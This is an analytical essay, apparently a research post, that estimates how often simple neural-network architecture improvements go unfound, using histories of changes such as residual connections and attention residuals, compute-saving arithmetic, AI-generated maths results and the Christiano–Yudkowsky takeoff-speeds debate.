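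OpenAI's October 2026 release comes closer to a sweep. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group counts as one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems posed. Most results came from a single procedure and took about three hours of computation by a ChatGPT Pro model.

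That 9 per cent could be too low or too high. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, which would make the share too low. Errors would make it too high, and the company has withdrawn three manuscripts, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) on thezvi. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims of solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

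Few of these results are likely to be simple. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians complained in late October that AI laboratories had flooded the field with papers people could barely understand. Some of the results on algorithms also have little practical use. A method in the release reportedly beats the suspected speed limit for multiplying long integers, but, like the fastest earlier methods, it is faster only for numbers too long to matter in practice.

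The largest sweep so far, and the least informative, is Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old student in France launched in November 2026. Volunteers use it to run their own AI agents on tens of thousands of open problems, and within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many solved problems from an encyclopedia of number sequences, whose open questions may never have interested anyone. Others were already known, or answered a question that somebody had translated incorrectly into Lean.

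### Comparing the fields

The 68 problems are the best match for architecture research, because they had many searchers, a definite score and a list fixed in advance. But the 4 per cent is too high for that comparison, because Bloom could only choose from problems that were still open. Including the equally important problems that mathematicians solved within a few years would enlarge the denominator without adding any late solutions.

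Another difference probably has the opposite effect. Mathematicians knew exactly which statement they had to prove, but architecture researchers have no such specific target, so they may miss a simple answer more easily.

| Field | Denominator | Share missed | Size of gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed skating | None | Unknown | Small, though skaters broke nine of ten records in a season | The early hinges may not have worked |
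| Families of exact algorithms | 113 families | Unknown; 14 per cent had very large gains | Up to a trillionfold on big problems | The shares do not show how late or how simple the better methods were |
| Erdős problems, AI screening with expert checks | 700 labelled open | 0.7 per cent, plus 1.1 per cent already in print | No common measure | Few people had tried many of them |
| Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 2.5 per cent | No common measure | Some statements were parts or variants of one problem |
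| Epoch AI's list, Astra's attempts | 68 | 3 per cent in the fixed-budget run, 7 per cent in all; 4 per cent with a simple answer | For problem 126, a minimum that grows as √n instead of log n | The list omits problems that people solved promptly |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 9 per cent, few of them likely to be simple | No common measure | OpenAI chose the problems and the results, and many proofs lack an independent check |

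## Simple changes to neural network architecture and how late they came

The most relevant evidence for the question is the field's own history. Researchers have changed the standard neural networks many times since about 2010, and most of the changes have a publication date and some measurement of the gain. We can therefore fill in the same columns that we used for devices, with compute saved as the measure of size.

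### From a lower loss to a compute saving

Experimenters usually report how a change affects the loss. A language model reads text as a series of short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.8 means a typical probability of e^(−1.8), or about one in six. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and the part above it is called the reducible loss.

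When developers train larger networks on more text, the reducible loss falls as a power of the training computation C:

L − E = A × C^(−β)

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, and A and β are numbers fitted to experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a β of 0.093 for small transformers. With β rounded to 0.1, an unchanged network needs 0.97^(−10), or about 1.36, times the computation to lower its reducible loss by 3 per cent. A new architecture that achieves the same reduction with no extra computation therefore has a compute saving of 1.36. A twofold saving requires lowering the reducible loss by about 7 per cent, and a tenfold saving requires about 21 per cent.

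The rule works reasonably well on real results. For *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of an 18-billion-parameter language model. The ordinary version reached a loss of 1.799, and a version with attention residuals (described below) reached 1.769. The researchers estimated the floor at 0.72, so the reducible loss fell from 1.079 to 1.049, or 2.8 per cent. The rule converts this to a saving of 1.33, and the researchers' own estimate, averaged over four sizes of network, was 1.35. Using the raw losses without subtracting the floor would give only 1.18.

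Because β is so small, though, an error of 1 per cent in the reducible loss changes the estimated saving by about 10 per cent. A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more useful model. In its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex compared how its trial runs ranked by loss on text held back from training with how they ranked on benchmark tests. The two rankings agreed only 42 per cent. Agreement rose to between 87 and 94 per cent when the company measured loss on selected web pages, code or benchmark questions instead.

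### The parts of one current model

The Yandex report describes a language model that anyone can download, a transformer with 48 blocks. Its parts give us a sample of inventions that nobody picked for being late. Each block has an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The model also uses normalisation, gated activations and attention residuals. We can add the older parts that these developed from and three changes from other recent work: rotary position encoding, gated attention and constrained hyper-connections.

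Two parts of the Yandex model are too elaborate to count as simple. Mixture of experts splits each feed-forward layer into 512 small networks and picks ten of them for each token, which requires extra mechanisms to balance the load. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the full record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary that the network keeps correcting. Without these two, the sample has ten simple changes.

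The sample over-represents successful parts, because developers don't keep those that fail. It also makes long waits look rarer than they are, as any sample from a fast-growing field does.

**Rectified activations.** Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results, and passes each sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. The logistic curve used to be a common choice. Its slope is never more than a quarter, so unless the parameters compensate, the error signal fades even faster than in the earlier example with derivatives of 0.9. The rectified activation returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the signal there.

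By the usual account, Kunihiko Fukushima used the rectified linear function in 1969, but it spread among neural network researchers only around 2010. AlexNet made it standard in 2012. AlexNet's developers reported that a small image network using the function reached a given training error about six times as fast as one using an S-shaped function.

**Residual connections**, which add a layer's input to its output, became standard after 2015. LSTMs had used a similar idea since 1997, carrying information forward by addition. The compute saving is hard to quantify because a very deep network without residual connections may not reach the same result however long it trains.

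**Normalisation.** A normalisation step rescales the numbers in a network to keep them in a steady range. The version in most current language models divides them by their root mean square. For 3 and 4, that is √12.5, or about 3.5, so they become 0.85 and 1.13. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced an earlier version for image networks and reported that it matched the original network's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They also raised the learning rate and changed other settings, so not all of the gain came from normalisation.

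These three changes are the best candidates for large, simple improvements that came late. All three would have worked with backpropagation, which became popular in 1986. Rectified activations came 24 years later, and the other two came 29 years later.

But the problem they solve hardly arises in a network of two or three layers, and few people trained deeper ones until graphics cards and large labelled datasets made it worthwhile. In 2012, AlexNet convinced most of the field that deeper networks were worth training. Counting from then, there was no delay for rectified activations and a three-year delay for residual connections and normalisation.

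As with the stethoscope, the missing parts may themselves have been the reason nobody trained deep networks. Banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, so a deeper network that trained reliably might have found customers. The wait may therefore have been 10 or 20 years. But the later date is more relevant to the claim about crowded fields, because far fewer people were looking for such changes before 2012.

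**Attention instead of recurrence.** An attention layer scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. Translation networks began using attention around 2014, alongside recurrent parts that read the text one token at a time. The transformer dropped the recurrent parts in 2017. Its core is short enough to count as simple, yet it came about three years after translation networks began using attention.

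Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in networks of up to 29 million parameters. They fitted the reducible loss as 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the transformer and 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Setting the two equal shows that the transformer's compute saving is roughly

C^0.28 / 4,200.

The saving is a factor of about 7 when the LSTM uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 49 at 10¹⁹. Each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it. The researchers' own figures are 7.9 in their small runs, about 77 at the computation levels of 2017, and 352 at those of 2023. They extrapolated the last figure, which compares LSTMs with early transformers, far beyond their experiments.

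In tiny networks, the transformer looks like only a moderate improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some changes might even harm small networks but help large ones.

**Refinements of the transformer.** The original transformer normalised the numbers after adding a layer's output to its input. Later designs normalise only the copy of the input that goes into the layer, then add the layer's output to the unnormalised input. Gated feed-forward layers, which Noam Shazeer tested in transformers in 2020, compute two sets of numbers from the same input and multiply them together, so one set controls how much of the other gets through. Rotary position encoding, from 2021, rotates a token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is 30 degrees per position, tokens 5 and 7 differ by 60 degrees, and so do tokens 105 and 107, so attention depends on the distance between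 tokens.

All three were feasible from 2017 but appeared about two to four years later. Gundlach and colleagues removed parts like these one at a time from a small transformer and found that none of the parts had been saving as much as a factor of two in compute. Normalisation mattered more than the activation function or the position encoding.

At least one of these parts may be unnecessary. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no position encoding.

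### Gated attention, constrained hyper-connections and attention residuals

Attention weights must add up to one, so a layer has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. It often puts most of it on the first few tokens, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the layer's output by a number between zero and one that the network computes from the current token, so the layer can pass on almost nothing. Networks with the gate had no attention sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

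Gates were familiar from LSTMs, so this change could have followed the transformer in 2017, but it came about eight years later. The report on the gate shows a lower training loss, but an outside test discussed below found no clear benefit.

Hyper-connections replace the single running sum of a residual network with several parallel ones, and mix them at every layer. The original 2024 version did not limit the mixing. If the mixing made the signal 10 per cent larger at each layer, 50 layers would multiply it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. *mHC* (2025) describes this instability and fixes it by requiring each row and each column of the table of mixing weights to add up to one. If two of the sums are 4 and 8, and each keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's, they become 5 and 7, which still total 12.

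*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model that uses the constrained version. The first version that stays stable in large networks came about eight years after the transformer.

Attention residuals apply attention to a network's layers instead of its tokens. In an ordinary residual network, each layer receives the plain sum of all earlier outputs. With attention residuals, each layer scores the earlier outputs and takes a weighted average. If three outputs score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, reported that a less demanding version, which groups layers into blocks, matched an ordinary network trained with 1.25 times the computation. Raschka puts the extra training cost at about 4 per cent.

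Both ingredients existed in 2017, but the combination came about nine years later. People were working on the problem during that time. Qin and colleagues list several related designs, including DenseNet (2017), which gave each layer access to all earlier outputs, and DenseFormer (2024), which averaged those outputs with weights that did not depend on the input.

Independent tests mostly support attention residuals. Qin and colleagues, who work at other institutions, measured a saving of 1.35, higher than the inventors' own figure, and 1.30 for constrained hyper-connections. They measured 1.58 for their own extension, which also looks at groups of neighbouring tokens, but nobody else appears to have checked that result. Yandex found that attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. If the reducible loss was about 1.1, as in Qin and colleagues'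 experiment, that is a saving of about 1.17.

Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that in deep layers the weights on earlier layers became nearly equal, so the network could hardly choose between those layers. They fixed this by averaging the change each layer makes instead of the running total after each layer. But Qin and colleagues describe Moonshot's original method as already averaging these changes, so Luo and Cai may have improved on a different version.

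The gains also overlap. In a smaller network, constrained hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027 and attention residuals lowered it by 0.031. When Qin and colleagues combined them, the loss fell by 0.037, less than the sum of the two, 0.058.

### Changes that failed in other people's networks

The parts of successful models are a poor guide to how often published ideas work. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that many did not improve performance (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). By a later count, about five gave a meaningful gain.

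*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained 20 versions of a network with 1.2 billion parameters, one of them unchanged. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings and compared average scores on 12 tests. They also trained the unchanged network three times from different random starting points. Its scores averaged 48.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so any smaller gain could easily be luck.

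Of the 19 changes, six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one useless change passes the usual 5 per cent test. Only two gains remained after a stricter correction for this. One then failed in a network of 3 billion parameters, where training broke down at about the same point in all three attempts.

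The one that remains is Softpick, a one-line change from 2025 that subtracts the average weight from each attention weight and replaces negative results with zero. Weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0. Softpick raised the score by 0.9 points. Without it, the network gained 1.6 points when the researchers made it 2.5 times as large and trained it on the same amount of text. If the score rises with the logarithm of computation, Softpick's gain matches that from using about 1.7 times the computation. This is an overestimate, because enlarging a network without giving it more text is an inefficient way to use computation.

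The study's title is more pessimistic than the results of its larger runs. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the unchanged network, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the researchers trained the unchanged network only once, and an unusually low score on that run would make all seven changes look better than they are.

The study also contradicts some of the results for the newest ideas. Gated attention, which Zhao and colleagues tested together with another change, made no clear difference. Unconstrained hyper-connections lowered the score by 2 points and attention residuals lowered it by 6, though both had helped in other researchers' networks. The researchers say their code did not allow the full version of hyper-connections. They also used the same settings for every change, which makes the comparison fair but puts ideas that need different settings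 at a disadvantage. Their attention residuals probably failed for a similar reason, since two other groups got gains.

This weakens the claim that a simple idea takes little work to try. A researcher who tested attention residuals in Tencent's setup would have given up on them.

Judging by loss alone could also have misled the researchers. Replacing the step that makes attention weights add up to one raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the test score by 16 points.

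### How the gains are distributed

One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Adding up the changes they could measure or estimate gave them a factor of about 3,360:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 for a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text
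- 2.6 for everything else they counted

Because these factors multiply, their shares of the progress are best compared by logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent. Most of the smaller improvements saved a factor of less than 1.5, and a few saved a factor of close to 2 or slightly more.

These totals are rough. If the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. One critic they cite says the starting estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because a model's measured efficiency is correlated with the amount of computation used to train it. The ranking is more reliable than the totals, since the transformer and the better balance explained most of the progress under every assumption they tried.

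Multiplying separate savings also exaggerates the total. Gundlach and colleagues used small networks to measure the saving from each improvement between the LSTM and the modern transformer. The individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

The nanoGPT speedrun is another example of many small gains. It is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. A copy of the record list on Ecosyste.ms starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants reached 3 minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near that time until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over three months.

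A fall from 45 minutes to 3 is a 15-fold speedup. The article lists 12 of the improvements that contestants had made by July 2025. If those 12 had accounted for the whole speedup equally, each would have cut the time by a factor of about 1.25. Some of them only made the code run faster, so the compute savings were smaller. No single trick seems to have provided most of the gain, though the contributions were probably uneven.

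Many of the latest speedrun improvements have appeared only in the project's code. Anyone who reads only papers would miss them, much as numerical analysts missed the fast Fourier transform in the 1942 article.

AI agents have also joined the contest. The company Prime Intellect used them for about 10,000 training runs and found that they were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. They struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. More searching of this kind would mostly use up the small gains.

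Large laboratories also make progress by combining improvements. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as the model's predecessor. The company credited two new forms of attention, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data.

Yandex tested its improvements one after another, training each version on 2 trillion tokens. Better data raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0, the new architecture then raised it to 68.6, and better settings raised it to 69.1. The gain from better data was more than twice the gain from the new architecture.

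### Two simple gains outside architecture

Researchers can also miss simple improvements in how they train a network. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in training computation for a larger network rather than more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that size and text should grow at about the same rate. People call this the Chinchilla correction, after the model Hoffmann's team trained.

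According to the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give, the old advice for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is to train a network with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. The corrected advice is to train one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. Following the corrected advice takes 3.7 times less computation to reach the same loss.

The correction was simple, since it changes only two numbers, but it came after just two years. Nobody noticed the mistake immediately because, by the same formulas, the saving was almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and only a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰, so small experiments would not have revealed it. Gundlach and colleagues also mention flaws in the original experiments, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

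Muon, which appeared in late 2024, is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each parameter at each training step. The usual rule, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters at once and evens out the step, so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. In its textbook form, the method repeatedly replaces the strength s of each direction with

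1.5s − 0.5s³.

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and approaches 1. The program can do this to every direction at once using only matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do quickly.

The Yandex report cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the training computation. In *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), switching from AdamW to Muon reduced a standard transformer's loss from 2.902 to 2.724. If the loss floor were 1.9, the rule above would imply a sevenfold saving in computation, which is hard to believe. The rule describes networks with well-chosen sizes and settings, and AdamW may have had poor settings in this comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar case, in which much of AdamW's apparent advantage over an older optimiser disappeared when researchers tuned the older one properly.

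Muon therefore saves about a factor of two, which is at the low end of moderate. Its mathematics is old, and it would have been useful at least since the transformer in 2017, so it came about seven years late. Of all the changes in this section, it comes closest to being a simple, valuable idea that a crowded field overlooked.

### The count

In the table, a change counts as late if the wait for it was longer than five years. The dates in brackets count the wait from 1986 instead of 2012.

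| Change | Feasible | Appeared | Wait in years | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified activations | 2012 (1986) | About 2010 | 0 (24) | About 6, in a small image network |
| Residual connections | 2012 (1986) | 2015 | 3 (29) | No finite figure in very deep networks |
| Normalisation | 2012 (1986) | 2015 | 3 (29) | 14 in training steps, in an image network |
| Attention instead of recurrence | 2014 | 2017 | 3 | About 8 in small networks, 77 at 2017 scale |
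| Normalisation before each layer | 2017 | About 2019 | 2 | Below 2 |
| Gated feed-forward layers | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | Below 2 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2017 | 2021 | 4 | Below 2 |
| Gated attention | 2017 | 2025 | 8 | Not measured |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 2017 | 2025 | 8 | 1.30 |
| Attention residuals | 2017 | 2026 | 9 | 1.17 to 1.35 |

Using the later dates, three of the ten simple changes were late, and none of the three has a measured saving of at least twofold. If we add the two gains outside architecture, Muon is the only one of the twelve that was simple, late and at least twice as good, and its gain is less than tenfold.

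Counting the wait from 1986 adds three changes to those that came late. Each probably gave at least a twofold saving, and the reported saving for normalisation is more than tenfold. Smaller changes to the start date also affect the result. If deep networks became worth training in 2009, when some researchers were already using graphics cards, residual connections and normalisation came six years later, which is just long enough to count as late.

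The lack of long waits before 2025 is partly due to the transformer being so new, since a refinement of it that appeared in 2021 could not have waited more than four years. The three late changes are also the three newest, so the refinements people find next may have waited even longer.

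## Estimating whether architecture research is missing a simple large improvement

At the start of 2024, at least three simple changes to the transformer were feasible but had not yet been found: gated attention, constrained hyper-connections and attention residuals. We can't list the changes that are missing now, but we can estimate how many there are from how often new ideas become feasible and how long each one then takes to be found.

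### Rate times wait

A hospital ward that admits two patients a day and keeps each for five days has about ten patients in it at any time. Ideas behave in the same way if we treat becoming feasible as admission and being found as discharge. If ideas become feasible at a rate of r a year and wait w years on average, the expected stock of missing ideas is

r × w.

The formula depends on the average wait, not on how much the waits vary, but it assumes that both numbers have been steady for much longer than a typical wait.

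Counting from 2012, the ten simple architecture changes dated above were missing for a combined 43 years. On an average day in the 14 years to 2026, about three of them (43/14) were missing. This is a minimum, because it leaves out every idea that nobody has found yet.

To turn an expected number into a chance, we can use the Poisson distribution again, as with the apples. If ideas become feasible independently of one another, the chance that none is missing is e^(−rw), and the chance that at least one is missing is

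1 − e^(−rw).

Suppose a moderate improvement, which cuts compute by a factor of two to ten, becomes feasible every three years and takes four years on average to be found. The expected number of undiscovered improvements is then 4/3, and the chance that there is at least one is 74 per cent. If large improvements are ten times rarer, at one every 30 years, and take as long to be found, the expected number is 4/30 and the chance is 12 per cent.

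People who say a crowded field leaves nothing simple to find are in effect saying that w is close to zero. Halving the wait for large improvements to two years would lower the chance from 12 to 6 per cent.

### Measured rates and waits

Those inputs were round numbers. The transformer's use of attention instead of recurrence is the only simple architecture change since 2012 that has clearly cut the computation needed by more than a factor of ten. Normalisation and residual connections may also count, although their savings are harder to determine. That makes one to three large improvements in 14 years, each after a wait of about three years.

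When the stock is constant, people find ideas about as fast as new ones become feasible, so we can use the rate of discovery for r. The table combines these rates with several measured waits.

| Large improvements counted | Average wait | Expected number missing | Chance that at least one is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only, 1 in 14 years | 3 years, its own wait | 0.21 | 19% |
| Transformer only | 7 years, from Potter's inventions after 1900 | 0.51 | 40% |
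| Transformer only | 10 years, from Clancy's rate for important ideas | 0.71 | 51% |
| All three, 3 in 14 years | 3 years, counting from 2012 | 0.64 | 47% |
| All three, 3 in 40 years | 20 years, counting from 1986 | 1.5 | 78% |

The seven-year wait is inferred from Potter's post-1900 inventions, a quarter of which took more than ten years. A constant yearly discovery rate would produce that share if the average wait were about seven years. The last row covers a period when few people were training deep networks, so it is weak evidence about today's crowded field.

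A rate estimated from a single find is very uncertain. By the usual 5 per cent standard, one find in 14 years is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 finds over that period. With a three-year wait, the chance of a missing large improvement then ranges from 0.5 to 70 per cent.

Nobody has published another simple change as large as the transformer in the nine years since it appeared, but this narrows the estimate only a little. If such changes come once every 14 years on average, the chance of a nine-year gap is 53 per cent. If they come three times every 14 years, it is 15 per cent. The higher rate therefore looks too high, or else there are fewer such changes left to find.

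The rate of discoveries is also misleading if feasible ideas take a long time to be found. If the average wait were ten years, people would by now have found fewer than half of the ideas that became feasible after 2012. One discovery would then suggest that about two ideas had become feasible and one was still missing, and the 51 per cent in the table would rise to about 69 per cent.

Moderate improvements are harder to count because the only architecture change in that range is the rectified activation, which had no wait if we count from 2012. Including two gains from outside architecture, the Chinchilla correction and Muon, gives three improvements in 14 years, with waits of 0, 2 and 7 years. The expected number still missing is then 9/14, and the chance that at least one is missing is 47 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the round numbers.

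The mathematical problems do not fit directly into the formula, because they give the share of open questions that had a simple answer people had missed, about 4 per cent. If architecture research had ten open questions and the same share applied, the chance that at least one had a missed simple answer would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent. But nobody has a list of the questions, and most of the answers would probably give much less than a tenfold saving.

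### The hard ideas pile up

If 90 per cent of ideas wait three years and 10 per cent wait 30, the average wait is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 years. The slow ideas contribute 3.0 of those 5.7 years, so they make up about 53 per cent of the ideas waiting at any one time. Only one idea in ten is slow, but each slow idea waits ten times as long as the others.

The stock would take 30 years to reach that mix. In a field that started with nothing missing 14 years ago, no slow idea would have been found yet. If one idea became feasible each year, 2.7 fast ideas and 1.4 slow ones would now be missing, so 34 per cent would be slow. A historian who studied the finds would see only three-year waits and would estimate that 2.7 ideas were missing instead of 4.1. Correcting the first row of the table by the same factor raises the chance from 19 to 28 per cent.

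Searching harder in the usual way would therefore help less than expected. If it halved the three-year waits but left the 30-year waits unchanged, the long-run stock would fall by only 24 per cent.

### How architecture research differs

Quick tests should shorten the waits and lower the estimate, but searching a large space of possibilities can still take a long time. A researcher who ran 100 tests a day would need about 27 years to try the million three-step changes in the earlier example. A thousand researchers could finish in ten days if they divided up the list, but researchers don't coordinate this way.

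Research teams often copy one another rather than choosing independently, which lengthens the wait before someone tries a given change. Suppose that each of 100 teams has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of trying one such change. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 18 per cent a year, and the average wait is between five and six years. If the same 100 teams work in groups of ten that all try the same things, there are only ten independent chances, so the yearly chance falls to 2 per cent and the average wait rises to about 50 years. Carriage builders copied one another in this way when they kept making four-wheeled designs.

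An idea that pays only at large scale has a later feasible date than its ingredients suggest. Suppose that a change saves nothing when a network is trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and that the saving then grows as

(C / 10²⁰)^0.2,

where C is the training computation. The saving is 1.6 times at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.5 at 10²² and 10 at 10²⁵, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4. Nobody could have gained tenfold from this change in 2017, so it would be wrong to say that people had overlooked a large improvement for nine years. Moving the date forward shortens the measured wait. But fewer teams can afford the largest tests, which lengthens it, and each increase in scale can make more ideas feasible, which raises r.

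Because companies keep some ideas secret, the number of missing ideas can be smaller for a company than for the public. If a company finds ideas three years after they become feasible, and everyone else learns of them two years later, the average stock of missing ideas is 3r for the company and 5r for the public. An idea missing from the published record may therefore already be in use. Publication dates also make some waits look too long, and ideas that companies never publish make the rate of finds look too low. Some of the effort that seems to go into finding missing ideas is wasted on ideas that another team has already found.

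Some of these effects raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody has measured how large any of them is. They widen the table's range more than they shift it. It seems defensible to put the chance that public research is missing a simple, large improvement between one in ten and a little over one in two. The chance that the leading companies are missing one is lower by an unknown amount.

### What happens when AI systems join the search

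AI systems began to take part in the search for better architectures in earnest in 2026, and they may raise the yearly discovery rate, though the effect of a higher rate is easy to misinterpret.

Take a field in which four ideas of any size become feasible each year, and people find a quarter of the missing ones each year. The stock settles at 16, because a quarter of 16 is four, and the field finds ideas exactly as fast as they arrive. Now suppose that AI systems double the rate, so that people find half of the missing ideas each year:

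| Year after the change | Missing at the start | Found during the year | Newly feasible | Missing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |

Finds double in the first year, then fall back towards four a year, because nobody can keep finding ideas faster than ideas become feasible. In total, the doubling produces eight extra finds, or half the original stock, so extrapolating from the first year would greatly overestimate the gain.

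The same rule applies to large improvements. If the expected stock is 0.21, doubling the discovery rate should eventually give roughly a 10 per cent chance of an extra find. With a stock of 0.71, the chance is about 30 per cent.

Those figures assume that AI systems also find the hard ideas twice as fast. If they struggle to produce new ideas, as the agents in the nanoGPT speedrun did, they will find the easy ideas and leave most of the hard ones. In mathematics, by contrast, a model found short proofs that specialists had missed for decades. Architecture research may be more like the speedrun, because a program can check a proof at once, while an idea that scores badly in a small network may still be good.

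AI systems could also raise r by making large experiments cheaper or inventing components that other changes depend on. More ideas would then become feasible each year, and the higher pace would last.

### Whether crude versions come first

Someone might find a large improvement and publish it in finished form, or the field might reach it in steps. At the rates of progress estimated for 2012 to 2023, a tenfold saving equals about two and a half to three years of ordinary improvement in training algorithms. A laboratory that achieved it in one step would be that far ahead of where its rivals expected it to be.

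Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued against expecting sudden large improvements on the way to human-level AI. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. If the finished version is extremely valuable, the worse one will already be very valuable. In architecture research, a change that cuts computation tenfold should therefore follow a cruder one that cuts it perhaps threefold, and the field would see two moderate improvements of about 3.2 times each.

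Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects powerful AI to arrive abruptly, answered the essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation. He accepted that crude versions come first, but denied that a version with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas carried a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it produced almost nothing.

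Each generation of neutrons in the reactor produces the next, and Yudkowsky compared multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 and a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion.

Deep networks multiply too, so his argument applies to at least one real architecture change, the residual connection. Suppose a cruder version passed on 0.95x + f(x) instead of x + f(x), in a network where f contributes almost nothing to the error signal. Each layer would keep 95 per cent of the signal. After five layers, 77 per cent would be left, and the crude version would look nearly as good as the real one. After 50 layers, only 8 per cent would be left. Whether people saw a benefit from the crude version would therefore depend on how deep a network they tried it in.

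Yudkowsky used normalisation as an analogy, describing an AI system that starts to work only after somebody tells its makers about normalisation. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best system in a field, because leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". He explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the same way. It broke the earlier trend because a large laboratory took over a problem on which individual programmers had set the records, and even that jump equalled only a few years of progress.

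Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the transformer mattered, but they disagreed about what it showed. When Yudkowsky asked whether it would appear as a jump on graphs of performance against size, Christiano said not really. He thought it helped significantly, but not by much compared with making models bigger, and he admitted that he had only one good graph in mind. Both can be right, because a large compute saving can look ordinary on a graph of results over time. A tenfold saving lowers the loss only as much as using ten times the compute would, and developers were already increasing compute tenfold every few years.

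Yudkowsky answered that a decisive new method might bring no big gain on existing tasks, and instead do well on less popular tasks where it improves faster with scale. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a post about the same dispute, discusses whether progress in early human-level systems will come mainly from moving along their existing curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. The LSTM and the transformer, for example, are on different curves.

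The history of attention partly supports Christiano. Translation networks that combined attention with recurrence were a crude, public version of the transformer. But a forecaster in 2015 would have had to guess that recurrence was the part to remove.

### A test case with four times less data

Later that year, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) argued over EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its typical scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of present-day AI. He also pointed out that score ratios mean little, and that the useful comparison is how many frames the older program would need to catch up. The writer Gwern estimated that it would need about four times as many.

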